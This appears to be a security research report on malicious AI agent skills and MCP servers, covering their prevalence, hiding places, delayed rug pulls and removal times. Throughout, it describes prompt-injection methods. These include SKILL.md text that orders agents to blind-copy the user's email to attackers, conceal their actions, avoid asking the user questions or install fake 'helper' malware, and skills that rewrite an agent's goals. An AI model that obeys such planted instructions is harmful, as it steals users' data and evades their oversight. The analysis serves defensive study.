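| Antiy CERT | ClawHub, including removed packages | 5 February | Malicious packages | Analysis of the historical repository | 1,184 | No matching total |
| Koi | ClawHub | 16 February | Malicious skills, running total | Continued scanning | 824 | No matching total |
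| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | Early 2026 | "Likely malicious" skills | Audit against a list of risks | 49 of 2,556 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub | 31 May | Skills rated malicious by ClawHub | Automated review | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% |
| Palmer, citing ESET | Public repositories | First half | Skills blocked as malicious | ESET's detection | Over 3,000 of 900,000 | About 0.3% |
| Kraishan | Official MCP Registry | August | Overt tool poisoning | Pattern scan of source code | 0 of 14,353 | 0% |
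| Kraishan | Official MCP Registry | August | Serious weaknesses, not malice | Pattern scan, corrected by hand checks | About 1,090 of 14,353 | About 7.6% |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare, because both sets of researchers started from a complete set of listed skills and a person confirmed the malicious ones. Koi's share of malicious skills is still about 75 times as high as Liu and colleagues'. ClawHavoc accounts for nearly all of that difference. Without its 335 skills, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the skills from their largest actor, Liu and colleagues would have found 72, or 0.07%.

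The share of ClawHub skills found to be malicious fell from 11.9% in February to 0.31% in May, mostly because ClawHub grew to more than twenty times its earlier size. The number of malicious skills fell only from 341 to 206, and even that drop may not be real, because the two counts used different methods.

A single publisher can change these percentages within hours, as hightower6eu did on 31 January. Counting publishers or campaigns would give steadier numbers, although it is often unclear whether several accounts belong to the same person. Antiy CERT found twelve accounts behind the 1,184 packages it counted but did not establish how the accounts were connected.

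The share of listed skills that are malicious differs from the chance that a user will install one, because some skills are downloaded far more than others. In June, the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical warnings among the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, which suggests that popular skills may be safer, though popularity can be faked. Antiy CERT recorded 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious packages that were still available on 5 February, but attackers had been inflating such counts, and the number of people who installed the packages is unknown.

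## How malicious behaviour is hidden inside a tool

An attacker can put a backdoor in a tool's scripts, in its instructions to the agent or in a settings file. The harmful part can also be outside the tool, in a program or library that the tool supposedly needs. Some backdoors stay inactive until a certain date or number of uses. The table shows how each method could work in a tool that emails meeting minutes.

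| Hiding place | What the user sees | What the agent reads | What runs | What a reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled script | The minutes arrive | An instruction to run the script, often not the script itself | The script, which sends the email and also steals files | The extra code, or a connection to an unexpected server |
| Instructions to the model | The minutes arrive | An order to copy every message to a stranger | The ordinary email function | The order, in SKILL.md or in a tool description |
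| False requirement | A setup step for a "helper" program | The same setup step | The helper, which is malware | A download link with no connection to the mail provider |
| Dependency | A normal list of software libraries | The libraries' names | A malicious library, when it is installed or loaded | The library's own code and publisher |
| Settings file | Usually nothing | Often nothing | A command that starts automatically | The command in the file |
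| Delayed behaviour | A tool that works normally at first | Harmless text at first | Any of the above, later | The condition in the code, or a changed description |

### Where the malicious parts are

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 malicious elements in the 157 skills they had confirmed, about four per skill. Examples include a command that downloads a program and an instruction to keep something secret. Most of the elements, 532 (84.2%), were in SKILL.md. Another 8.5% were in executable code, and the other 7.3% were in settings files and elsewhere.

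SKILL.md contained 84% of the 632 elements, but only 209 of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the model, so at least 323 of the elements in SKILL.md must have been something else. The most common type, with 159 cases, was downloading and running code from elsewhere, which can be done with a single line of text in SKILL.md.

One actor's template produced 370 of the 632 elements, so the percentages largely describe how that actor wrote skills. Most skills also have no script files to hide anything in. Even so, a reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed most of the harmful content.

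*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, October 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection. VirusTotal judged 6,637 of the 35,878 submitted skills it covers to be malicious. Of these, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. The collection is not a random sample of any repository, so these numbers don't measure how common malicious skills are.

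### Stealing data and controlling the agent

Liu and colleagues classify 110 of the 157 skills (70.1%) as Data Thieves, which cause outside code to be downloaded and run, usually to collect passwords and keys. They classify another 16 (10.2%) as Agent Hijackers, which override the agent's instructions. Eight skills do both, and the remaining 23 do neither.

The overlap of eight is far smaller than expected by chance, and Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers follow two distinct strategies. Much of this pattern again comes from one actor, who made at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves. Other actors made between 25 and 35 Data Thieves and about 15 Agent Hijackers. Outside that one actor's campaign, Agent Hijackers were therefore roughly half as common as Data Thieves, compared with one seventh as common overall.

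The names describe methods better than motives. Liu and colleagues write that the hijackers want control rather than data, but one of their main examples is a skill that secretly copies the user's email to an attacker.

### Bundled scripts and programs

One skill for making PowerPoint presentations was a near-exact copy of a legitimate 484-line skill, with three lines added. These lines told the agent to run a "backup" script on the user's file, and the script silently uploaded the file to the attacker's server. To the agent, they looked like an instruction to make a backup. A reviewer could have found the upload by reading the script, or the added lines by comparing the copy with the original, but would probably have missed both if they had only skimmed the skill.

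Attackers rarely scramble their code to make it unreadable. Liu and colleagues found scrambled code in only 15 of the 157 skills. Scrambling can attract attention because the author of a small, harmless script has little reason to do it, so a readable script called "backup" looks less suspicious.

Compiled programs are harder to review because they come without readable source code. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises research by the company AIR Security into an attacker who had been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. The copies contained a renamed but genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with its valid signature intact. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious library from the same folder, and the library installed an infostealer. A reviewer who checked only the updater's signature would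 have found nothing wrong, but its presence was a better clue because a coding skill had no need for a text editor's updater.

An attacker can also split the harmful behaviour between the instructions and a script. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, describes attacks in which SKILL.md has the agent prepare a file that a bundled script then uses to do the damage. Neither part needs to look fully malicious alone, so a reviewer has to read them together.

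### Instructions addressed to the model

The skill that copied the user's email used no malware, so an antivirus program would have had no malicious file to detect. Its SKILL.md contained instructions for the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in conversation. The agent used only its normal email function, and a user who asked for an email to a colleague would have seen it arrive as expected. Anyone who opened SKILL.md, however, could have read the instructions.

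Other skills in the same collection interfered more directly with the user's oversight. A connector for the messaging service Slack banned the agent from using its function for asking the user questions. Another skill was disguised as a safety tool that would make the agent more truthful, and its instructions included a claim that its rules were impossible to bypass.

Few attackers make such text invisible. VirusTotal found concealed instructions in only 90 of its 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%):

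- 56 placed the instruction after a long run of blank lines.
- 28 put it in an HTML comment, which web pages don't display but an agent reads.
- 6 used invisible Unicode characters.

These are minimum counts, because VirusTotal included a skill only if the concealed part contained the instruction it had flagged as malicious. A reviewer can find all three by reading the raw file instead of the formatted page. In most of the other malicious skills, the harmful text or code was visible to anyone who opened the files, although attackers often worded it to look routine.

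Concealment may also make an attack less reliable. Guo and colleagues generated 3,757 malicious skills and had a coding agent use each one in an isolated environment. The skills with malicious code produced the expected behaviour in 94.5% of cases, compared with 75.8% for those that relied on instructions alone. The rate was 89.7% when the whole skill was written around the harmful instruction, but 62.5% when the instruction was in comments or invisible characters. The rates for instructions overstate how often an attack would succeed, because they include cases in which the agent recognised the instruction and refused it.

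### False installation requirements

Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the attacker falsely claimed that the user or agent had to install a program before the skill would work. Koi had found the same method in the ClawHavoc campaign.

One of these skills offered access to Google Workspace, Google's office software. Its prerequisites section listed a required program, openclaw-agent, with an outside download address. This looked to the user like ordinary setup documentation, and the agent read it as a step to complete before the task. The malware was in the download, not in the skill, but a reviewer could still have asked why a skill for Google's software needed a program from an unrelated source, or why an OpenClaw user needed to install another "agent".

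The 86.3% figure reflects a few large campaigns more than attackers in general. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%). Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, so their sample favours prolific attackers who had already been caught.

False requirements are an old trick, but they are more dangerous when an agent can install software on its own. A person following setup instructions might stop after searching for the program's name, noticing that the download comes from a strange site or seeing a warning from the operating system. An agent with permission to run commands can download and start the same program in seconds, while the user waits for a result.

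According to the security company PromptArmor, agents are also more susceptible than human users to manipulation by an untrusted package or web address, because they have less background on their tasks. Guo and colleagues explain that an attacker can present harmful actions as progress on the task. The attacker can describe reading passwords as "authentication setup", for example, or running a command as starting a helper. Even a user who has to approve the command may see it as part of the job they requested.

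An agent could also refuse, or check the download more patiently than a hurried person would. If it lacks permission to run new programs, it can only pass the request on to the user. The 607 skills show how attackers wrote their instructions, but not how many agents followed them.

### Dependencies and settings files

A dependency is a software library that a tool's code uses. The user sees at most a list of names, and the agent may install the whole list with one command. A malicious library can then run during installation or when a script loads it. To find it, a reviewer has to inspect each library, the libraries it uses in turn, and the exact versions that would be installed.

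PromptArmor found that half of skills include outside packages or web addresses. A review of a skill's files doesn't cover those packages or the pages at those addresses. A skill may tell the agent to read a page whose owner can change it at any time.

An attack can also start in an ordinary library and spread to an agent's tools. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses a February 2026 attack that used npm packages with names similar to those of popular ones. Besides stealing credentials, the packages set up a malicious MCP server that the developer had never chosen to install, and registered it with coding assistants such as Cursor. The server would have appeared as an unfamiliar entry in the assistant's list, but a thorough review of every tool repository would not have stopped it, because it arrived through npm.

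Settings files are easy to overlook because people rarely open them. Google Cloud describes one that a code editor processes when the user opens a project folder, and that leads to the download and execution of outside code. Liu and colleagues found several versions of this method in agent skills:

- One skill included a settings file with the attacker's login details for an MCP server, so anyone who installed the skill was connected to the attacker's workspace.
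- Another used hooks, which are commands that the agent's application runs automatically before or after each tool call, to send the results to outside servers.
- A third sent all requests for the language model through the attacker's server, which exposed every prompt and document in them.

In the last two cases, the application around the model handles the harmful part, and the model might never read it. A careful model would therefore offer little protection.

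### Functions missing from the description

Liu and colleagues also compared each skill's public description with its behaviour. In 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%), they found at least one function that two reviewers independently judged impossible to infer from the description.

| Type of undocumented function | Share of all such functions |
|---|---|
| Connection to an undisclosed server | 47.2% |
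| Behaviour that starts only under a condition | 18.4% |
| Other, such as silent changes to files | 16.7% |
| Scrambled code | 11.0% |
| Instructions in comments or markup | 6.7% |

Undisclosed connections were more than four times as common as scrambled code. A reviewer may therefore learn more by checking where a tool sends data than by looking for scrambled code.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a skill's description with its behaviour as the most effective test, arguing that honest developers have no reason to hide functions. But honest developers do leave things out of descriptions, such as a connection for error reports or a script downloaded from GitHub. The comparison also misses the other 42 malicious skills, in which the reviewers found no undocumented function. For those, a reviewer has to judge whether the described behaviour is acceptable.

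Liu and colleagues classify malicious skills by sophistication, and their definitions require basic skills to have no undocumented functions and advanced skills to have at least one. The increase they report, from 0% of basic skills to 100% of advanced ones, therefore follows from the definitions.

### Behaviour that waits for a condition

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server, productivity-suite, that was harmless for a user's first three tool calls. It offered two functions, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The security company Pillar Security discovered the server in August 2026, while its publisher was still promoting it.

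1. An agent's application connected to the server and received two ordinary descriptions.
2. The agent used the functions, which worked as described. The server counted the calls from each application separately.
3. After the third call, the server returned different descriptions. They directed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to conceal this from the user.

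The names of the functions stayed the same. The server could notify applications that its list of functions had changed, and those that supported these notifications could fetch the new descriptions without any action by the user. An application that read the list only once might not have received them. For the attack to work, the model also had to follow the new descriptions and have access to the files.

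A reviewer who made one or two test calls would have seen a harmless text tool. But from the start, the server's public source code contained the malicious text and the rule that released it. Unlike in a rug pull by update, the publisher did not have to change any code after people had installed the tool, so pinning the version would not have helped. Reading the source would have exposed the attack, as would comparing the descriptions before and after several calls.

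The publisher tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. One GitHub account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two would have added the server to directories. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no project had merged any. The report identifies no victims, so the case shows only that somebody attempted this method in public.

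The condition can also be a codeword, and Liu and colleagues found two skills that stayed dormant until a particular one activated them. A condition alone is weak evidence of malice. In the Deadbugz case, the incriminating part was the text that appeared after the third call.

### Ordinary malware and attacks specific to agents

These tools mostly do the same kinds of damage as other malware. Guo and colleagues found that the code of the calculator skill that gave an attacker control of the user's machine differed from that of a malicious PyPI package only in the attacker's address. Of their 703 published skills, 691 (98.3%) did things that malicious software packages also do, such as installing malware or stealing credentials.

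The way the attack starts is newer. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs it or another program loads it, whereas a malicious skill can act during a task the user requested. The attacker also no longer needs to write a program. One sentence was enough to divert the user's email, because the agent already had a working email function and permission to use it.

The remaining 12 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent itself. Five redirected its goals, three overrode its instructions, two replaced its identity, one bypassed its safety rules and one distorted its answers. A skill called autonomous-mobile-builder limited the agent to one fixed reply and forbade it to explain what it was doing. In two others, a script rewrote the agent's prompt so that its purpose became serving the attacker's project, which included spreading to other agents.

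Some of these changes can outlast the skill. A skill called project-init added a command to the agent's settings. The command downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never used the skill again. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also reports skills that change what an agent does in later sessions. Deleting the skill's folder may therefore not be enough, and anyone cleaning up also has to check the agent's settings and stored memory.

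The 1.7% probably understates how many attackers target the agent itself, because two accounts published most of the skills in the sample. If neither account published any of the 12 skills that attack the agent, those 12 make up 9% of the 134 skills from everyone else.

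## How a tool becomes malicious after it has been checked

The result of a security check holds only if nothing relevant changes before someone uses the tool. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Agent tools are especially exposed because much of what determines their behaviour can change separately, and some of it is outside the tool's own files.

| What can change | Who can change it | What a second check would have to examine |
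|---|---|---|
| Package version | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's login | The differences between the old and new versions |
| Tool description | The publisher or the server's operator | The text that the server sends now |
| Remote server | The operator | The server's current behaviour, since its code is out of reach |
| Linked content | The owner of the web page | The page as an agent would fetch it today |
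| Dependency | The library's publisher | The exact library versions on the user's machine |
| Owner of the source repository | Anyone who obtains the old account name | Whether the same person still controls the account |

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. The code for its official MCP server is on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, an npm user with 31 other packages uploaded a copy of that code to npm as "postmark-mcp". Postmark says it had not published the server on npm by then.

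By Koi's count, the first fifteen versions sent email as they were supposed to. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that made the developer's address a hidden recipient of every message. Password resets, invoices and internal memos would also have gone to the developer. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change, and its researchers wrote to the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Koi calls the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

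Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the code of version 1.0.18, the last release. The email function had no input for a hidden recipient, so a user who reviewed and approved each call would not have seen the extra copy. The server's confirmation after sending a message also listed only the intended recipient.

Snyk compared the clean version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found that the only notable difference was the hidden recipient, so a reviewer checking the changes in each release would probably have spotted it quickly.

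Only two days passed between the first upload and the malicious version, so the dates don't support Koi's account of a betrayal of trust built up over months. Users are more likely to have trusted Postmark's name, or the genuine GitHub project with the same title, than the package's track record. The attack had the form of a rug pull, but it depended at least as much on impersonation. Koi says it does not know why the developer added the line, and the fifteen clean versions could have been preparation or a new package's ordinary early fixes.

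The number of victims is unknown. Koi's estimate is an extrapolation:

- The package had 1,500 downloads a week.
- Koi guessed that 20% of these were in active use, which it took to mean about 300 organisations.
- It guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000.

Only the downloads were counted. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, including the clean versions. One organisation can also download a package many times, and automated services download new packages without using them. The real number of affected organisations could therefore be far below 300.

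### Why the newest version can arrive unasked

An application that uses a local MCP server stores the command that starts it. The command often begins with npx for a server from npm, and with uvx for one from PyPI. These programs look up a package by name, download it if necessary and run it in one step. If the command includes no version number, they can choose the newest version available, so a user who approves the package name also approves code the publisher has not yet written.

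Suppose someone added postmark-mcp to an agent by name alone on 16 September 2025. The server would have started with a clean version. If the application downloaded the package again two days later, it would have received the version that copied emails, even though the user had changed nothing.

According to Astral, which develops uvx, the program downloads the newest version of a tool the first time it runs it, then reuses that copy until the user requests another version or clears or refreshes the cache. npx can also reuse a copy already on the machine. Cached copies can protect a user from a bad update, but they can also keep a malicious version running after its publisher has withdrawn it.

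Companies that run agents in automated jobs may start each job on a fresh virtual machine, which has no stored copy of the tool and must download it again. Willison, in *Using uvx in GitHub Actions in a cache-friendly way*, describes how to avoid downloading from PyPI on every run by setting a cut-off date and saving the files between jobs. uvx then ignores any release after that date, so the setting also keeps out a later malicious update until someone moves the date forward.

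Pinning prevents unexpected changes to the tool itself, but not necessarily to its dependencies. The settings of postmark-mcp listed five libraries and allowed later compatible versions of each. A user who pinned the clean version 1.0.15 could still have received new library code with a fresh installation.

Kraishan's scanner looked for a more extreme form of this, where a server's dependencies had no version limit. It flagged 425 of the 14,353 MCP servers it could scan. After correction for false alarms, the share was about 2.8%. The share of servers whose libraries can change is probably much higher, because version ranges like those in postmark-mcp are common in npm packages.

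New code can also do harm before an agent calls any of its functions. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, describes a package that imitated the official MCP server for PostgreSQL databases. Its installation script sent information about the user's computer to an outside address.

### Changes in the official MCP Registry

Kraishan used the version history in the same August 2026 census to measure how often listed tools change. Of the 21,643 servers in the official registry, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next, making 37,160 comparisons in all.

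About half of the servers (51.1%) had changed in at least one of these respects, and 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers stayed the same.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
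| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and these alone account for about nine in ten of the servers in that group. The description is the short text in the registry's listing, and a developer may have rewritten it only to fix a typo or mention a new feature.

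The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more. An application that looks up one of these names again gets an address on a different host, with no warning from the protocol. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves were malicious, and most were surely routine, such as a developer switching to cheaper hosting. But neither the registry nor the application could distinguish a routine move from a takeover, because both would look the same in the registry's records.

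The count also leaves out changes an operator makes without moving to a new host, so the 370 moves are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of rug pulls.

More fundamentally, the registry does not record tool definitions (the names, descriptions and inputs that a server gives to the model). Kraishan found none in the 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. If a publisher adds a hidden instruction to a tool's description, the registry has no earlier text to compare it with. It would not have shown that the Deadbugz server replaced its descriptions after three calls.

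Among servers that changed at all, the median time from first publication to first change was less than a day. This doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a typical server had already changed on the day a user reviewed it, because the time isn't measured from when the user installed it. New developers often correct a listing within hours, and someone who installed the server a month later would have reviewed the corrected version.

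Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. These weaknesses were vulnerabilities, not backdoors, and the finding does not show that the changes caused them. Kraishan suggests that the changes and the weaknesses both reflect careless development. Code size, which the comparison did not adjust for, may also contribute, since larger projects had more weaknesses and may well be updated more often.

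### A harmless skill with a replaceable page

A skill can turn harmful while all its files stay exactly the same. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with brand-landingpage, a skill it had written for the purpose. The skill offered to build a web page for a brand with Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR proceeded:

1. AIR proposed the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are users' marks of approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared to share the collection's popularity.
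2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. The skill sent agents to an outside web page for Stitch's setup instructions. AIR controlled the address, but at first it led to Google's genuine documentation.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The new one had agents download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

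Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones Skills.sh uses, had marked the skill as safe. They examined the files in the skill but not the page it linked to. Following the link during the scan would not have helped much, because the page was still genuine then.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the skill's file, which was still on GitHub in September. The instructions in it were to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install anything missing and avoid giving the user technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest developer could write the same instructions for a new product. The only thing wrong was the link's address, which contained Stitch's name but did not belong to Google.

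Before AIR changed anything, a careful reviewer could have looked up Google's real address on Google's own site. Hoppe thinks anyone who did not know that address had no chance of noticing, which is true of a typical user. No reviewer could have read the later page, because it did not exist yet.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills which fetch outside content are risky, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. A repository could refuse such skills, or require them to include a copy of the instructions they need. Refusing them would exclude many skills, since PromptArmor found that half include outside packages or web addresses. Requiring a copy would work for setup instructions, but not for a skill whose purpose is to read pages that change, such as news or prices.

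AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the email addresses its script sent back. This is in principle a better measure than downloads, because the script had to run before AIR received anything. But nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and AIR used the same report to promote a managed skill marketplace it was launching. The method would have worked the same way with far fewer agents.

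### Copied skills that later stole credentials

A month later, an attacker used a similar delay to steal credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The campaign's most successful part was a set of copied Paperclip skills on Skills.sh.

- **2 July 2026:** The attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name like Paperclip's and copied the project's entire source repository into it.
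- **5 July:** The copied skills first appeared on Skills.sh. They were identical to the originals.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project, but not to the skills.
- **11 July:** The attacker added a harmful setup guide in seven places among the skills. On the same day, the skills ranked eighth on the Skills.sh list of trending skills.
- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and the source repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report.

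The harmful command was in the setup guide, a separate file for agents to open only when Paperclip was not installed or running. The main SKILL.md files still described legitimate tasks, and several skills referred agents to another skill that contained the guide. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against using the genuine package.

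An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched for passwords, cloud credentials and login keys in 127 places on Macs and Linux machines and 108 on Windows, then sent what it found to the attacker. Because the agent downloaded the program during installation, the attacker could have replaced it at any time without changing the skills.

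By 11 July, an approval given on 5 July no longer showed that the listing was safe, but the listing kept its name and the install count from when it was clean. Anyone who installed a skill after the change received the new version straight from GitHub. People who already had a clean copy would have received the harmful guide only if they updated or reinstalled the skill.

The harmful text was in the skill's own files from 11 July, unlike AIR's page. A scan of all the files on or after that day could have found the command, but a scan of SKILL.md alone would have missed it. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI in July, and researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

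TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of reserved package names with empty packages and believes attackers were keeping them for later. An empty package passes any check of its contents. People also reserve names for innocent reasons, so these are at most a warning sign.

### What 1.7 million installs measure

By 2 August, the copied Paperclip skills had more than 1.7 million installs on Skills.sh. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people and says it does not know how many victims there were.

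The figure comes from the program that installs the skills. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, the program reports each installation, and the site removes duplicates only within the same hour. Someone who installs a skill on Monday and again on Tuesday can therefore count twice. Users who have switched off reporting are not counted, and Mintlify documents that the program also switches reporting off in automated build systems. The total can therefore be higher or lower than the actual number of installations.

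Adding the skills' install counts together probably distorts the total most. One command can install several skills at once, and each has its own counter. On 11 July, the leading copied skill had 7,800 installs and the six on the trending list had 46,600 between them, almost exactly six times as many. This suggests people were installing them as a set. By early August, several of the counters were close to 300,000. The 1.7 million therefore more likely represents about 300,000 installations of the set, which still include repeats.

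Some of the installs may not have been genuine. One skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, when the attacker's GitHub organisation was three days old. Attackers had inflated download counts on ClawHub earlier in the year. Removing duplicates within an hour makes inflation harder but does not rule it out. Zenity Labs presents no evidence that these counts were inflated.

The install count cannot be converted into a number of stolen credentials, because even a genuine install did not necessarily lead to a theft. The total includes copies from before 11 July, and later copies did harm only if an agent opened the setup guide, had permission to run the command and ran it. An agent on a machine where Paperclip was already running might never have opened the guide. The count does show that the skills were prominent on the site for weeks.

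Install counts from different repositories are not comparable. ClawHub counts the unique users who have reported installing a skill, according to OpenClaw, and does not subtract those who later uninstall it. A person who installs the same skill on ten different days would add one to ClawHub's count and up to ten to Skills.sh's.

### Skills with abandoned GitHub names

In all these cases, the person who made the change already controlled the tool or the page, but a stranger can also gain control through an abandoned GitHub username. Li and Gao counted 516 listings of MCP servers exposed in this way, but did not test whether GitHub would allow a takeover. GitHub blocks some takeovers by permanently retiring the names of source repositories that were popular before their owners changed usernames.

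Holzbauer and colleagues tested this for skills. They registered the abandoned usernames and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the names of the old source repositories, but did not create any repositories. GitHub would have allowed it for seven source repositories, which 121 listed skills pointed to.

| Index | Source repositories open to takeover | Skills that pointed to them | Most stars on one source repository |
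|---|---|---|---|
| Skills.sh | 5 | 77 | 48 |
| SkillsDirectory | 2 | 44 | 159 |

The 121 skills are a tiny part of the more than 100,000 on the two indexes. Those on Skills.sh had a median of only 25 downloads, although one had 2,032. The true number of such skills is probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only source repositories with at least five stars.

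Holzbauer and colleagues report no case in which an attacker had taken over one of these skills. They kept the usernames so that nobody else could register them, and they reported the problem to both indexes. A thorough safety review of the original skills would not have prevented a takeover, because even if the developer was honest and the files were harmless, a new owner could have published different files at the same address.

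The researchers recommended that the indexes store and distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. A stranger who obtained an old GitHub address then couldn't replace the files that users download. SkillsDirectory already offered downloads from its own website, but its command-line program still tried to fetch the skills from GitHub. A publisher could still upload a malicious update to an index that hosts its own files, but the index would receive the update before users did and could check it.

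## How long malicious tools stay available

In 2026, PyPI blocked malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library, about two and a half hours after their upload. The copied Paperclip skills stayed on Skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious. Neither removal deleted the copies that people had already installed. Such complete dates are rare for agent tools.

A malicious tool's life can be divided into four periods:

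| Period | Starts | Ends | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harmful version goes online | Somebody reports it | Any user, researcher or company that recognises it |
| Removal | The first report | The repository blocks or deletes it | The repository's operator |
| Remaining copies | The repository's removal | The last public copy disappears | The operator of each mirror, index or copied project, separately |
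| Installed use | The first installation | The last user deletes or disables it | Each user, or the user's employer |

The period of installed use overlaps with the other three. The detection period starts when the tool becomes harmful, which can be later than its first upload. Attackers can also withdraw a tool themselves, as the developer of postmark-mcp did after Koi contacted them.

### LiteLLM and the cost of each hour

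Malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use language models from many companies, were available on PyPI for 152 minutes. They stole credentials during installation. PyPI's *Incident Report* says the attacker published them using a login token that had leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package about 1 hour 12 minutes later.

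The number of affected downloads can be estimated with a simple formula:

affected downloads ≈ download rate × share fetching the newest version × time available

People normally download LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and so fetched the newest version. At those rates, there would be 103,000 to 129,000 malicious downloads in 152 minutes. PyPI counted just over 119,000.

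This match does not test the formula, because PyPI derived the unpinned share from the same incident. At the normal rate, there would have been about 258,000 downloads in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI puts the normal rate at 15 to 20 million a week, so the share could be anywhere from 39% to 53%. Larson (2026) repeats the 40% to 50% estimate in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, but Larson is one of the two PyPI security staff who handled the incident, so this is not a second measurement. Testing the formula would require an estimate of the share from another period.

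The formula is still useful for estimating what a faster or slower response would have changed. The attack averaged 783 malicious downloads a minute.

| Time available | Malicious downloads |
|---|---|
| 79 minutes (quarantine at the first report) | About 62,000 |
| 152 minutes (the actual time) | 119,000 |
| 4 hours | About 188,000 |
| 24 hours | About 1.1 million |

Even if PyPI had reacted instantly to the first report, about half of the downloads would still have happened. Wider use of version pinning would also have reduced the number. If only 10% of installations had fetched the newest version, there would have been about 26,000 malicious downloads in the same 152 minutes.

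The formula counts every download, including repeat downloads to the same machine, so the number of affected machines grows more slowly than the figures in the table, especially over days or weeks.

The formula sometimes has to change for agent tools. If a skill was malicious from its first version, as in the ClawHavoc campaign, the share of downloads affected is 100%. A remote MCP server has no downloads to count, so the relevant number is how many agents call it while it is malicious.

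Users can also wait before installing new releases. PyPI, for example, recommends setting the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. That would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another library compromised in the same series of attacks. The malicious telnyx versions were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. A similar delay would not have been long enough for the Paperclip skills. Waiting also works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, and it can hold back urgent security fixes.

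### What the figures for package registries measure

Malicious packages used to stay up much longer than LiteLLM's did. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) examined 174 malicious packages published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby package registry) between 2015 and 2019. Packages were publicly reported an average of 209 days after upload. The median was 67 days, but a few packages that lasted for years raised the average, including one that went unreported for 1,216 days.

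These numbers could be too high or too low. The researchers identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, often from mirrors and archives. Packages that stayed up longer were more likely to have been copied there, which would raise the average, while the omission of undiscovered packages would lower it.

Duan, Alrawi and colleagues studied 651 malicious packages, mostly from the same registries, and found that 20% had persisted for more than 400 days (*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, 2020). They had discovered 339 of these packages themselves by scanning over a million, so their sample includes many that everyone else had missed. They also found that popular malicious packages tended to disappear sooner, possibly because more users could notice a problem. LiteLLM is extremely popular, so its 152 minutes may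 be a poor guide to how long an obscure package would stay available.

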